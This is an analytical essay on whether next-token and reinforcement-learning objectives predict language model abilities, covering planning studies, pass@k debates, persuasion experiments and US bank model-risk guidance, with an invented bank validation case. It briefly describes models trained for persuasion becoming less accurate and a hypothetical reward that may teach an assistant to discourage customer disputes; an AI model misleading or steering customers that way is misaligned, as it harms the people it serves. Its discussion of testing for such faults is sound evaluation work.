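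To test whether the earlier words in the second line had led up to the rhyme, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model supply a new last word. All the models picked a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance. The effects were stronger in larger and instruction-tuned models but also appeared in base models, so post-training can't be the whole cause.

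Maar and colleagues call implicit planning a universal mechanism, but these results do not support so broad a claim. In most of the models, the intervention worked only at the last word of the first line. Changing the values there may simply make the network process that line as if it had ended differently. A model that uses that word only when generating the rhyme would then also change its ending, without having planned it. The altered words in the middle of the second line are better evidence of planning, but other researchers found that these words prepared for the rhyme less than one would expect.

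Hanna and Ameisen tested this in Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The largest model rhymed about 60 per cent of its couplets, and they could steer it to a new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. They then kept steering towards the new rhyme while the model finished either its original line or the altered one. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the altered words had done little to prepare for it. Near the end of a line, these models seem to retrieve the sound that ended the previous line and find a word to match. In a small minority of couplets, features for a specific word appeared early enough to set up a short phrase such as "in the night".

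The choice between "a" and "an" gave clearer evidence of planning. The smallest Qwen-3 models always chose "a". The 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80 per cent of the "an" cases right, and did worse when the researchers switched off its features for the coming noun. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models had such features too, and strengthening those features fivefold corrected many of the models' mistakes.

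Ma and Rui studied models with up to 70 billion parameters and distinguished the information a model contains from the information it uses. In the largest Qwen, Gemma and Llama models they tested, a simple readout could predict the coming rhyme from the internal values at the line break. They then replaced those values with ones from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, up to 63 per cent of second lines switched to the other rhyme, with a wide margin of error (48 to 78 per cent) because the test used only five pairs of prompts. Almost none switched in Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, which had the information at the line break but took the rhyme from the word before the break.

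Maar and colleagues, with their own method, also found that Gemma 3 27B was one of the few models they could steer at the line break. All of these models were trained to predict the next token, and the one that moved its rhyme to the line break was much smaller than Llama. A reviewer could not have predicted which model would do this from its training objective or its size.

### A path that next-token training fails to find

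The best counterevidence comes from Bachmann and Nagarajan, who built an easy planning task that next-token training fails to teach. The model gets a starting point, a goal and a list of links between numbered points, and has to write out the path. The map is shaped like a star, with several arms leading away from the start and only one reaching the goal.

A small example has two arms. The links, in random order, are 2→9, 5→3, 8→2, 6→1, 5→8 and 3→6. The start is 5, the goal is 9, and the correct path is 5, 8, 2, 9. The easy way to find it is to work backwards from the goal. Only 2 leads to 9, only 8 leads to 2, and only 5 leads to 8, so the first step must be to 8.

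Next-token training, however, always shows the model the correct earlier part of the path. This practice, called teacher forcing, makes a much simpler method available, which is to find a link that starts from the last number and copy the other end:

| Correct path so far | Number to predict | Links that start from the last number | Loss with the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 5→3 and 5→8 | 0.693 |
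| 5, 8 | 2 | 8→2 | 0 |
| 5, 8, 2 | 9 | 2→9 | 0 |

The shortcut gets two of the three predictions exactly right, for an average loss of only 0.231. But the model has to guess the first step between two arms, so it reaches the goal half the time. With five arms, it would succeed a fifth of the time.

Once a model has learned the shortcut, it has no loss left to reduce on the later numbers, so those numbers can't train it to prepare for them in advance, as later tokens do elsewhere. Only the loss on the first number can still improve the model, and predicting that number better than chance requires performing every backward step correctly. If the network could try ten different operations at each of three steps, there would be 1,000 combinations, and a partly correct one would do no better than a guess. With nine steps, there would be a billion. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove, under some simplifying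 assumptions, that the search grows exponentially with the number of steps.

The researchers trained transformers and a Mamba network on 200,000 examples, some models for up to 500 passes, until the models fit the training data perfectly. On new maps of the same shape, the models did no better than choosing an arm at random. To confirm the cause, the researchers gave the models a random first step. Nearly all the models then followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

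The failure disappeared when the researchers trained models to produce the path in reverse order (9, 2, 8, 5 in the example). Each point has only one link leading into it, so the reversed path involves no choices, and even networks trained from scratch solved the task. The researchers also tried hiding the correct earlier numbers during training, which removes the shortcut. This worked on some of the easier maps, but in most cases the models couldn't even fit the training data.

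*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) describes the task as a proposed counter-example to the idea that next-token prediction is enough to learn any task. Models can learn the reversed version with the same objective, so the claim is much narrower. Next-token training fails here when the first token of the answer depends on later ones, and those later tokens are easy to predict from what came before. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), models trained with next-token prediction on other path-finding tasks held a comparatively large amount of information about later steps before producing the next one. Similar models looked only a few tokens ahead on text from an artificial grammar.

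Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the same problem affects story writing. A novel may present a conflict, then a backstory, then a resolution that depends on the backstory, so the writer has to work out the backstory before writing the conflict. A model that sees the correct opening during training can learn to predict the resolution without learning how to set it up. They admit that this is hard to test.

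### Whether errors compound

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has a different objection that doesn't depend on what the model learned. A language model continues from its own output, so a wrong token affects everything after it. The chance that a whole answer is right then shrinks with its length, as it does under exact-match scoring. With an error rate of 1 per cent at every token, the chance is $0.99^{200}$, or about 13 per cent, for an answer of 200 tokens and 0.004 per cent for one of 1,000. On this argument, even a very good next-token predictor would almost always fail at long tasks.

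The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that there is only one correct answer and that mistakes are permanent. Most questions have many acceptable answers, and a clumsy word usually does no lasting damage. Bachmann and Nagarajan also point out that software can check a model's output, return to the point of an error and try something else, or the model can criticise and revise its own work. If such checks fixed nine errors in ten, the effective error rate would fall from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, and about 82 per cent of 200-token answers would be right. Trained agents now complete tasks far longer than 200 tokens, which they could hardly do if every mistake were permanent.

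Compounding errors can also stop a model from carrying out a good plan that it has learned. The model tested on the star-shaped map never learned a plan. It goes wrong at the first step, and Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that no checking software could extract a plan from it. A program could still have the model try every arm and keep the one that reaches the goal, but then the program would be the one looking ahead.

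### What the objective rules out and what it makes hard

In principle the objective rules out no kind of planned writing. The probability of any sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i\mid x_{<i})$$

Some set of next-token probabilities describes any text, however carefully its author planned it, and a perfect predictor would produce those probabilities. The network's design imposes firmer limits than the training objective does. Maar and colleagues cite an argument by Kambhampati and colleagues (2024) that a system that spends a constant amount of time on each token can't be reasoning in a principled way by itself. This argument would apply to any training objective, and it has less force when a model writes out its steps, because each extra token gives the model more computation.

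The next-token objective makes some planning hard to learn. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan only after they have used up simpler ways of reducing the loss. Teacher forcing may also make training less likely to encourage planning, because a model that wrongly predicts "a" still gets the correct "an" before it has to predict "accountant". Some forms of reinforcement learning may encourage planning more, because the model has to continue from its own mistakes. These are Hanna and Ameisen's hypotheses, which they did not test.

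A model can produce good output without planning, so finding out whether it plans requires looking inside it. Qwen-3 14B rhymes most of its couplets but seldom chooses the earlier words in a line to lead up to the rhyme. Evidence from one task also may not apply to another. Hanna and Ameisen found separate mechanisms for choosing articles and for rhyming, and in Gemma 2 9B the parts of the network that carry a rhyme contribute little when the model answers questions.

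Outsiders usually can't inspect a commercial model in this way, but they can test it on tasks that need planning. A lending memo that opens with its recommendation poses the same difficulty as the path on the star-shaped map, because the model must write the conclusion before the analysis it depends on. A bank could have the model write the same memos with the recommendation first and then with it last, and count how often the recommendation changes.

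## How much ability comes from training and use after pretraining

Claude went through both pretraining and post-training, so it is unclear which stage taught it to plan rhymes. The same is true of nearly every ability of a finished model. If a bank buys a model whose abilities come mostly from post-training, a reviewer who starts from the next-token objective may be examining the wrong stage of training.

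The loss of OpenAI's base models on the company's own code barely changed between GPT-4, released in March 2023, and GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. Over the same period, the company's score rose from 125.8 to 152.0 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number and is built by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI. The scores shift a little between editions. A later Epoch AI table lists GPT-5.2 at 153.8, and the group's page on the model, *GPT-5.2*, lists it at 155.

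GPT-3.5 scored 118.6 and GPT-4 scored 125.8 in the same edition of the index. The loss fell by about 0.08 between those two models, while the index rose by 7 points. After GPT-4, the loss barely changed, but the index rose by another 26 points. The margins of error are wide for the older models, but the ranges for GPT-4 (115 to 133) and GPT-5.2 (149 to 157) don't overlap.

A forecast of OpenAI's progress based on pretraining loss alone would therefore have missed most of it. Pretraining still mattered, because GPT-5.2 also began as a next-token predictor, and without that start its later training would have had almost no sensible answers to reward. The base models may also have improved more than the loss indicates, since it covers only code and the change of tokenizer may distort it. Part of the rise in scores comes from using more computation on each answer, because Epoch tested GPT-5.2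 at an extra-high reasoning setting that GPT-4 didn't have.

The timing suggests that reasoning sped up progress. After OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, the best score on the index rose by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI used less computation to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, but GPT-5 scores 150 and GPT-4.5 scores 137. By Epoch AI's estimate, models with reasoning training need roughly a tenth of the pretraining computation to reach the same performance. We can't tell from these figures whether the later training taught the models something new or made them use what they already had.

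### From a prompt to a training method

Researchers found that models could write out their reasoning without having been trained to do so. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google gave the largest PaLM model eight solved examples followed by a new school mathematics problem. PaLM solved about 18 per cent of the test problems when the examples contained only questions and answers, and about 57 per cent when they also showed the working. Its parameters were the same in both cases, so the prompt drew out an ability the model already had.

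A base model won't reliably reason step by step, since much of its training text gives answers without showing the working. According to OpenAI's safety documentation, GPT-5.2, like o1 before it, learned to reason this way through reinforcement learning.

The usual method works on problems whose answers a program can check, such as a sum with one right result or a piece of code with tests. Researchers call it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Training tries to maximise

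$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a problem, $y$ is a whole answer that the model writes, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model's probability distribution over answers. The reward $r$ is 1 if the checker accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't. $J$ is therefore the chance that the model solves a randomly chosen training problem.

Suppose the model writes eight answers to a problem and the checker accepts two. The update makes the tokens in those two answers more probable and the tokens in the other six less probable. The model has no written solution to imitate, and the program checks only the final result, so bad reasoning that happens to reach the right number gets the full reward.

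Unlike the next-token objective, this formula specifies an ability, which is getting the right answers to a certain set of problems. A reviewer can learn something from it, as from the definition of a "bad" account in a scorecard, but can't tell from it how far the skill will carry over to problems outside the set.

### Counting success over many attempts

People who think that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) mostly draws out what a base model can already do start from the fact that a model can't be rewarded for a correct answer it never produces. The best-known evidence for their view comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared base models with trained ones by letting both try each problem many times.

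Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

In a hypothetical test with two problems, the base model solves problem A 30 per cent of the time and problem B 2 per cent of the time. After training, the model solves A 90 per cent of the time and never solves B.

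| Attempts | Base model, problem A | Base model, problem B | Base model, average | Trained model, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 2% | 16% | 45% |
| 10 | 97% | 18% | 58% | 50% |
| 100 | 100% | 87% | 93% | 50% |

With one attempt per problem, the trained model scores nearly three times as high as the base model. With a hundred attempts, the base model almost certainly solves A and probably solves B, while the trained model still solves only half the problems.

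Researchers can't observe $p$ directly, so they sample more answers than they need and count the right ones. If a model gets 2 of 10 answers right, 56 of the 120 ways to choose three answers include no right answer. The other 64 include at least one, so the estimate of pass@3 is 64/120, or 53 per cent.

Yue and colleagues applied the measure to mathematics, programming and questions about images. For mathematics they compared Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion against versions that other groups had trained with RLVR directly from these base models. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as the number of attempts rose into the tens and hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 per cent at 128 attempts. Another trained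 model was almost 30 per cent ahead of its base model at one attempt, but its base model also overtook it with more attempts.

Developers commonly give base models worked examples, but the researchers gave them none, so they probably didn't overstate the models' ability. They also checked for lucky guesses, which become more likely with more attempts. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, they read the reasoning behind every correct answer to the hardest questions a model had solved, where average accuracy was below 5 per cent. The base model had solved 25 such questions, 24 of them at least once by valid reasoning. The trained model had also solved 25, with valid reasoning for 23. Guessing is hardly a problem for code, because a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck.

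Yue and colleagues then checked how probable the trained models' solutions were under the base models. They found the probabilities high enough to conclude that the base models could already produce this reasoning. On their account, RLVR makes good answers more frequent but doesn't make new ones possible.

This evidence has limits. The programming and image experiments mostly compared RLVR with models already tuned to follow instructions, rather than with base models. The models were also small compared with commercial ones. And saying that a model "can" solve a problem becomes meaningless if $k$ is large enough, since a program typing random tokens would eventually produce every correct proof. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this, but answer that their base models succeeded within 128 to 1,024 attempts, which is feasible for a laboratory. A bank drafting lending memos would find even ten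 attempts awkward unless it could recognise the good one, and no program can pick out the soundest memo the way tests can pick out working code.

### Why training can lose a problem it could have kept

In the invented example, the base model overtakes the trained one only because training lowered the success rate on problem B from 2 per cent to zero. If training had not changed that rate, the trained model would have stayed ahead or level at every number of attempts. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) generalises this point. It considers Yue's finding alongside a rival result from Liu and colleagues, who argue that longer reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve and keeps it ahead of its base model. The paper's theorem treats both results as cases of one conditional statement. Roughly, the curves must cross if training lowers the model's success on hard problems that the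 base model occasionally solved, but need not cross if it doesn't.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) suggests how the loss happens. If the base model solves a problem 1 per cent of the time and training samples eight answers, there is a 92 per cent chance that all of them are wrong. Training may then shift the model towards another approach before any right answer has been rewarded. The paper therefore predicts that most of the loss occurs on problems near the edge of the base model's ability. Training keeps sampling right answers to easy problems, and the base model has little ability to lose on hopeless ones. The argument assumes an idealised model with only two ways of answering, but it explains how the same training run can raise a model's average score and narrow the range of problems it can solve.

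If this is right, the falling curves at large $k$ come from a fault in current training methods and don't show that reinforcement learning can't add anything. The paper claims only that its remedy prevents the losses, and says the remedy doesn't discover solutions absent from the base model.

### Problems the base model never solved

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) replies to Yue more directly by looking at individual problems instead of totals. It took the problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts and tested them again after each pass of ordinary RLVR. The trained model could solve some of them, but the gain didn't appear in the overall score because the model now failed an even larger number of problems that the base model had solved.

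Some of that movement would happen without any training. A model with a 0.2 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 60 per cent chance of failing 256 times in a row, and then a 40 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256. This objection applies less to a second experiment in the same paper. The researchers trained the model only on problems for which none of eight sampled answers had succeeded, and the total solved within 256 attempts rose above the base model's on both benchmarks. Training on problems the model already solved more often could lower the total. The choice of training problems therefore helped determine whether the total rose or fell, even with the same reward. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a related claim about training in a planned order.

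However, it isn't always clear what counts as a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a model can start solving problems that were out of reach just by getting better at steps it could already do. As with exact-match scoring, if errors are independent, the chance of solving the whole problem is the product of the chances of getting each step right. On a problem with 40 steps, a model that gets each step right 70 per cent of the time succeeds about once in 1.6 million attempts. If training raises per-step accuracy to 95 per cent, it succeeds about 13 per cent of the time.

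Training seems to have elicited an existing skill if we look at the individual steps, but to have created a new one if we look at the whole problem. I find it hard to see what further fact would decide between these descriptions, and the distinction may not matter to a reviewer. The base model would almost certainly have failed every one of 256 attempts at the whole problem, so testing it would not have revealed what it could do after further training.

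*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RLVR improves behaviour by changing which outputs the model favours at the end, while leaving its internal representations of arithmetic reasoning errors largely unchanged. This is closer to Yue's view that RLVR draws out abilities the model already has, though the finding concerns only one kind of error in one kind of task.

Yue and colleagues don't extend their conclusion to all post-training. They found that distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger one, can introduce new reasoning patterns and widen the range of problems a model solves. Distillation commonly uses the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining, applied to different text. A reviewer therefore can't tell from the loss formula alone whether a stage of training will add abilities or only bring out ones the model already has.

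### Persuasion

Mathematics suits this dispute because a program can mark the answers, whereas success at persuasion depends on what happens in another person's mind. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in 2025 by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reports the largest experiments on persuasion. The three experiments had 76,977 participants and used 19 language models to argue for positions on 707 political issues. The researchers varied model size, post-training, the prompt and whether the model tailored its arguments to the person.

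Post-training aimed at persuasion made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and prompting up to 27 per cent. Larger models were also more persuasive, but the researchers concluded that size and personalisation were likely to matter less than post-training and prompting. If a conversation normally moved opinion by 8 points out of 100, a 51 per cent increase would raise that to 12.1 points and a 27 per cent increase to 10.2. Both percentages are the largest effects found, so a typical change of prompt or training would increase persuasiveness by less.

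A prompt changes no parameters, so the finished model must already have had any ability that prompting brought out. Post-training could have brought out an existing ability or added a new one. The equivalent of Yue's test would be expensive to run, because it would mean trying a hundred arguments on comparable people to see whether any argument worked.

The techniques seem to have worked largely by getting models to bring more information into the conversation. The researchers checked 466,769 factual claims and found that where these methods made a model more persuasive, they also tended to make it less accurate. In this case, a reviewer could have foreseen the risk from the training objective, because a model rewarded only for changing people's minds can become more persuasive at the expense of accuracy.

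*AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, reports that AI systems beat champion debaters and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. These comparisons measure how persuasive the finished systems are, not how much pretraining, post-training and prompts each contributed. But they do show that persuasion is too substantial an ability to treat as a minor side effect of predicting text.

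### What a test of the base model can bound

If post-training only elicited abilities, a developer could find the limits of a future product by testing its base model, because no tuning would enable the product to do something the base model had failed to do in enough attempts. Tests of the base model can't establish those limits if post-training creates abilities.

The evidence on RLVR supports a rough bound on total scores for open models of moderate size, under the training methods that Yue and colleagues examined, but not a bound on any particular task. Even 256 straight failures at a task rule out only success rates above about 1.2 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A model that succeeds once in 200 attempts on average could easily fail all 256, and that rate is often high enough for reinforcement learning to make the right answer common. Repeated failure is therefore a weak guarantee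 that further training won't produce a dangerous ability, such as breaking into a computer system.

The bound can also mislead in the other direction. A base model may solve a problem within 100 attempts that the finished model never solves, because later training made it consistently use a different approach. A bank that used the base model's results would be relying on an ability its product had lost.

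Most banks couldn't run these tests on a commercial model, because the developer sells the finished system and keeps the base model to itself. A bank can ask the developer which problems it used in later training, what it rewarded, and whether the model learned from another model's answers. The bank should also ask to be told when any of that changes. Even if a vendor truthfully says that a new release has the same base model as the old one, the new release may reason better, argue more persuasively and get more facts wrong.

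## What validators can conclude from an objective, and what they must test

A bank that asks a vendor how its model was trained is doing model validation, and American regulators rewrote their guidance on validation in 2026. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had issued the old guidance, SR 11-7, in April 2011. It made reviewing a model's theory and design part of validation, alongside checking its performance. A bank can learn a lot about a credit scorecard from such a review, but less about what a language model can do, because the next-token objective is compatible with almost any level of ability.

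SR 11-7 was supervisory guidance, not law, though some banks seem to have read it as a list of duties. In 2025 the OCC clarified that its guidance did not require community banks to validate their models every year.

### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2. In its bulletin on the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC also withdrew a 1997 document on examining credit scoring models.

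Validation still includes assessing conceptual soundness, but the agencies now accept that evaluating a model's theoretical construction suits only some models. For others, they say it may be more practical to use interpretability measures, which help explain how a model reaches its outputs, or to compare the model with alternatives. This approach would be sensible for a network with a trillion parameters and no written theory. However, a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI, such as chatbots and systems that act through software tools, because the agencies consider them too new and fast-changing. A bank could therefore apply the guidance to a neural network that detects card fraud, but not to a language model that explains the blocked payment to the customer.

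The guidance is also awkward to apply to language models because developers build base models without a particular bank task in mind. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies write that good development generally starts with a clear statement of purpose, which then guides the choice of data, methods and tests. With a base model, the bank has to define the purpose after the model is built.

SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. For generative AI, the agencies expect each bank to determine the controls through its own risk management. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion column in American Banker, objects that bankers must sort out many of their AI concerns for themselves.

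The agencies also promised a formal request for information "in the near future" on model risk in general and AI in particular, including generative and agentic systems. Such requests let regulators collect views before deciding whether to make rules. A Reuters report of 12 June, CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, still described the request as planned, and the agencies do not appear to have published it by the end of November. The FDIC has separately asked for comments on its examinations of banks' information technology, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

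### Classing risk by consequences

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence*, which introduced a framework to help examiners assess banks' use of generative and agentic AI. The federal government now uses "super intelligence" as its name for artificial intelligence in general, so the title does not indicate how capable a system is.

The framework's main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure grow. The OCC suggests that a bank may classify risk by those consequences, the authority it delegates and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. A simple rules-based program that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

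This method suits language models because a bank can list and review everything a system is allowed to do, even though nobody can list everything it is able to do. The bank still has to consider abilities, because a drafting assistant that seems harmless might write a persuasive memo with a false figure in it, and a loan officer might act on the memo.

According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), one of several law firms' commentaries, examiners may sort uses into four tiers by considering seven factors:

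- the consequences of a decision;
- whether the bank can reverse it;
- its effect on customers or finances;
- the system's autonomy;
- the sensitivity of the data;
- how well the bank can explain the output;
- where the system came from.

Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) gives some of the OCC's examples. Real-time credit decisions are in the top tier, and messages an agent sends to customers unprompted are in the second.

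Three of the framework's sixteen components apply most directly to a validator's work, and the first is permitted use. Before deployment, and again after a material change, a bank may document what the system is for, what it is not for, which data it can access and when a person must step in. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) quotes the OCC's suggestion that banks state these limits "in terms that can be tested rather than as a general capability description". For example, a tester can check whether a system "states a fee only if it appears in the current schedule, and passes disputes above $500 to staff", but "helps customers with their accounts" is too vague for any test to contradict.

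Mayer Brown also reports that a bank may treat activity outside the approved purpose as a control failure even when the result looks reasonable. This could apply to an assistant that answers a customer's tax question correctly, because the bank never tested the assistant's tax advice and the next answer may be wrong.

The OCC considers some established principles of model risk management instructive for generative AI. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may adjust how often and how independently it validates a system based on the possible consequences, the pace of change and the system's reliance on outside models. Steptoe adds that a single validation may not be enough when a model's outputs vary or a vendor keeps updating it.

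The range and rigour of testing may likewise depend on how much the model's use matters. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026) lists methods including adversarial tests, red teaming and using one language model to judge another's answers. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* adds that banks should account for the possibility that models invent facts or respond differently to similar prompts.

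The framework creates no new requirements or supervisory expectations, and Steptoe notes that banks aren't expected to assess themselves against it. It covers only institutions the OCC supervises, though state supervisors published their own framework in September. A bank would still be unwise to ignore it, because in October, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC were already asking banks how they limit, monitor and shut down AI agents.

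### An invented review

Suppose that a national bank wants to use a vendor's language model in its app, to answer questions about fees, interest rates and disputed card payments. With each question, the bank's software gives the model the current fee schedule. The model can look up the customer's account and open a dispute, and the vendor hopes the bank will later let it waive fees. The bank, the vendor and all the figures are invented. The validator has six kinds of evidence:

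| Evidence | What it supports | What it cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| Training objective | Guesses about likely faults, especially from the reward in later training | That the assistant can or cannot do a particular task |
| Data summary | A choice of subjects, languages and dates to test | That an ability is absent, or how good it is |
| Reached loss | That the base model predicts the vendor's test text better than its predecessor did | That answers about this bank's fees are right, or that a rival's model is worse |
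| Task tests | An error rate for questions like those in the test | An error rate for other questions, or after a change |
| Inspection of internals | An explanation of the answers that researchers examined | That the model always works that way |
| Monitoring records | A list of the faults that someone noticed in use | The absence of unnoticed faults, or what customers will ask next |

The vendor says it pretrained the model with the next-token objective, then used reinforcement learning to reward every conversation that ended without a transfer to staff. Because of the pretraining, the model may give a familiar figure when the correct one is unusual, as GPT-4 did when it counted 29 letters as 30. The reward is more worrying because a customer who gives up on a dispute also ends the conversation without a transfer, so training may have taught the model to discourage disputes. The validator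 can't tell from the document whether it did, but has reason to test for it.

The data summary lists web pages, licensed books, code and old customer-service conversations, all from before January 2026. In March the bank cut its overdraft fee from $35 to $29. The model can't have learned the new fee in training, so unless it guesses, a correct answer must come from the schedule in the prompt. The validator can check this by changing the fee to an invented $31 in a test copy of the schedule and seeing whether the answer changes. The assistant may also speak Spanish, even though the summary doesn't mention it. GPT-2, for example, learned some French from text that its developers had meant to remove.

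The vendor reports that the base model's loss on the vendor's own test set is 0.60 bits per byte, down from 0.64 for the previous version. This is decent evidence that the base model has improved, if the vendor trained both versions on similar text. It is very weak evidence that the model states fees correctly. At that loss, a 1,000-byte reply would take about 600 bits. Giving the correct fee only a one-in-four chance would add 2 bits, or about 0.3% of the total. A model could therefore have an excellent average loss and still be unreliable about the fee, which is the number that matters to the customer.

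For the task tests, the bank draws 2,000 questions at random from past enquiries, and staff count a reply as wrong if any fact in it is wrong. They find 16 wrong replies, or 0.8 per cent. Allowing for chance in which questions were drawn, the true rate for such enquiries is probably between 0.5 and 1.3 per cent. At 40,000 conversations a month with one question each, that is roughly 200 to 520 wrong replies a month. The bank can now discuss whether that is acceptable and whether its human staff do any better, which it could not do with the earlier evidence.

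A single pass through the questions can miss errors the model makes only occasionally. If the model gets a question wrong one time in 20, the tester would have to ask that question about 60 times to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the error at least once. That is too many repetitions for all 2,000 questions but reasonable for the 30 or so whose wrong answers would do the most harm.

The vendor also supplies a report on the model's inner workings. Its researchers found an internal signal that is active when the model copies a fee from the schedule, and when they suppressed it, the model went back to $35. This is better evidence than a correct answer alone because it explains how the model got the answer. But the researchers examined only 50 prompts, all in English, and may have published only the ones that worked. The bank can't repeat the experiment without access to the model's parameters,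 but it can ask whether the vendor examined any of the questions the assistant got wrong.

Finally, the bank has monitoring records from a pilot with 10,000 customer conversations. Complaints reveal errors that customers noticed, but a customer who doesn't know the fee has no reason to complain when the assistant misstates it. Staff therefore plan to read 500 randomly chosen conversations a month, which should give a fair idea of ordinary quality but not of rare, serious failures. If the assistant revealed another customer's details once in every 10,000 conversations, that would happen about four times a month after launch, and the chance that any of the four would be among the 500 is only about 5 per cent. Morrison Foerster reports that the OCC's framework covers both average performance and rare events that could do serious harm, and the two need different kinds of monitoring. For the rare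 events, software could check every reply for account numbers that don't belong to the customer.

### Whether to review the objective at all

Some reviewers regard objective review as an empty exercise for language models. Their reasoning is easiest to state with the odds form of Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{P(\text{sound}\mid e)}{P(\text{unsound}\mid e)}=\frac{P(e\mid\text{sound})}{P(e\mid\text{unsound})}\times\frac{P(\text{sound})}{P(\text{unsound})}$$

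Here $e$ is a piece of evidence, and "sound" means fit for this use. Suppose sound models pass a task test 95 per cent of the time and unsound ones 20 per cent. A pass then multiplies the odds that the model is sound by 4.75. But vendors would describe pretraining as next-token prediction whether or not their models were sound, so for that description the first fraction on the right is 1, and reading it should not change a reviewer's confidence in the model.

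On this view, the review also does some harm. It adds a paragraph to validation reports that could describe any vendor's model, and a committee may take that paragraph as a sign that someone has checked the theory. An outside reviewer usually can't confirm that the description is true. The time would be better spent on tests, and SR 26-2 already allows for models whose theoretical construction isn't the practical thing to evaluate.

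Others reply that reviewing the objective still catches errors and helps the reviewer see where failures are likely and what to test. The invented vendor's reward is the kind of error they mean. Unlike the next-token formula, the reward differs between vendors, and a reviewer can find the flaw in it without running the model. The persuasion experiments in *Science* are a real example, since methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A bank that learns its vendor rewarded sales or customer approval should look for inaccurate answers first.

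For pretraining, the formula is most useful for deciding how to allocate testing. In the random sample, 100 of the 2,000 questions involved unusual figures, such as a 29-day notice period. The model got 6 of those wrong, compared with 10 of the other 1,900. With so few unusual questions, the true error rate on them could be from about 3 to 12 per cent. A validator who expects trouble there can write 1,000 more such questions. If the model gets 60 of them wrong, the range narrows to 5 to 8 per cent. Unusual questions are only 5 per cent of what customers ask, so the validator has to give them that weight when estimating the overall error rate, which stays at about 0.8 per cent.

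In this case, anyone who sorted the 16 errors would have noticed the same weakness without any theory. But sorting errors would not reveal a weakness on a kind of question so rare that the random sample contained none, such as one about an account with a negative interest rate. To test for such a weakness, the reviewer needs a reason to write the question before seeing an error, and an idea of what training rewarded can provide that reason.

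The sceptics are therefore right that the next-token formula should not raise anyone's confidence that a model is fit for use. They are wrong to extend this to the whole of training, because the rewards in later stages can contain mistakes that a reader can spot. A reasonable compromise is to keep the review of training objectives short and judge it by whether it leads to tests.

### Testing beyond the intended use

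Neither the objective nor the data summary lists everything the assistant can do, so the validator should try tasks that the bank doesn't want it to do. These might include recommending an investment, drafting a legal complaint, judging whether someone is a good credit risk, or talking a customer out of a dispute. For these tests, it doesn't matter whether later training created an ability or drew out an existing one, because customers use only the finished system.

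Examiners want to know whether AI tools can infer data beyond their authorised limits, according to sources in the Reuters report carried by CNA. An assistant that reads card payments might infer from pharmacy and clinic payments that a customer is ill, even without being given medical records. A tester could create a fictitious account with such payments and ask the assistant what it can infer about the account holder's health.

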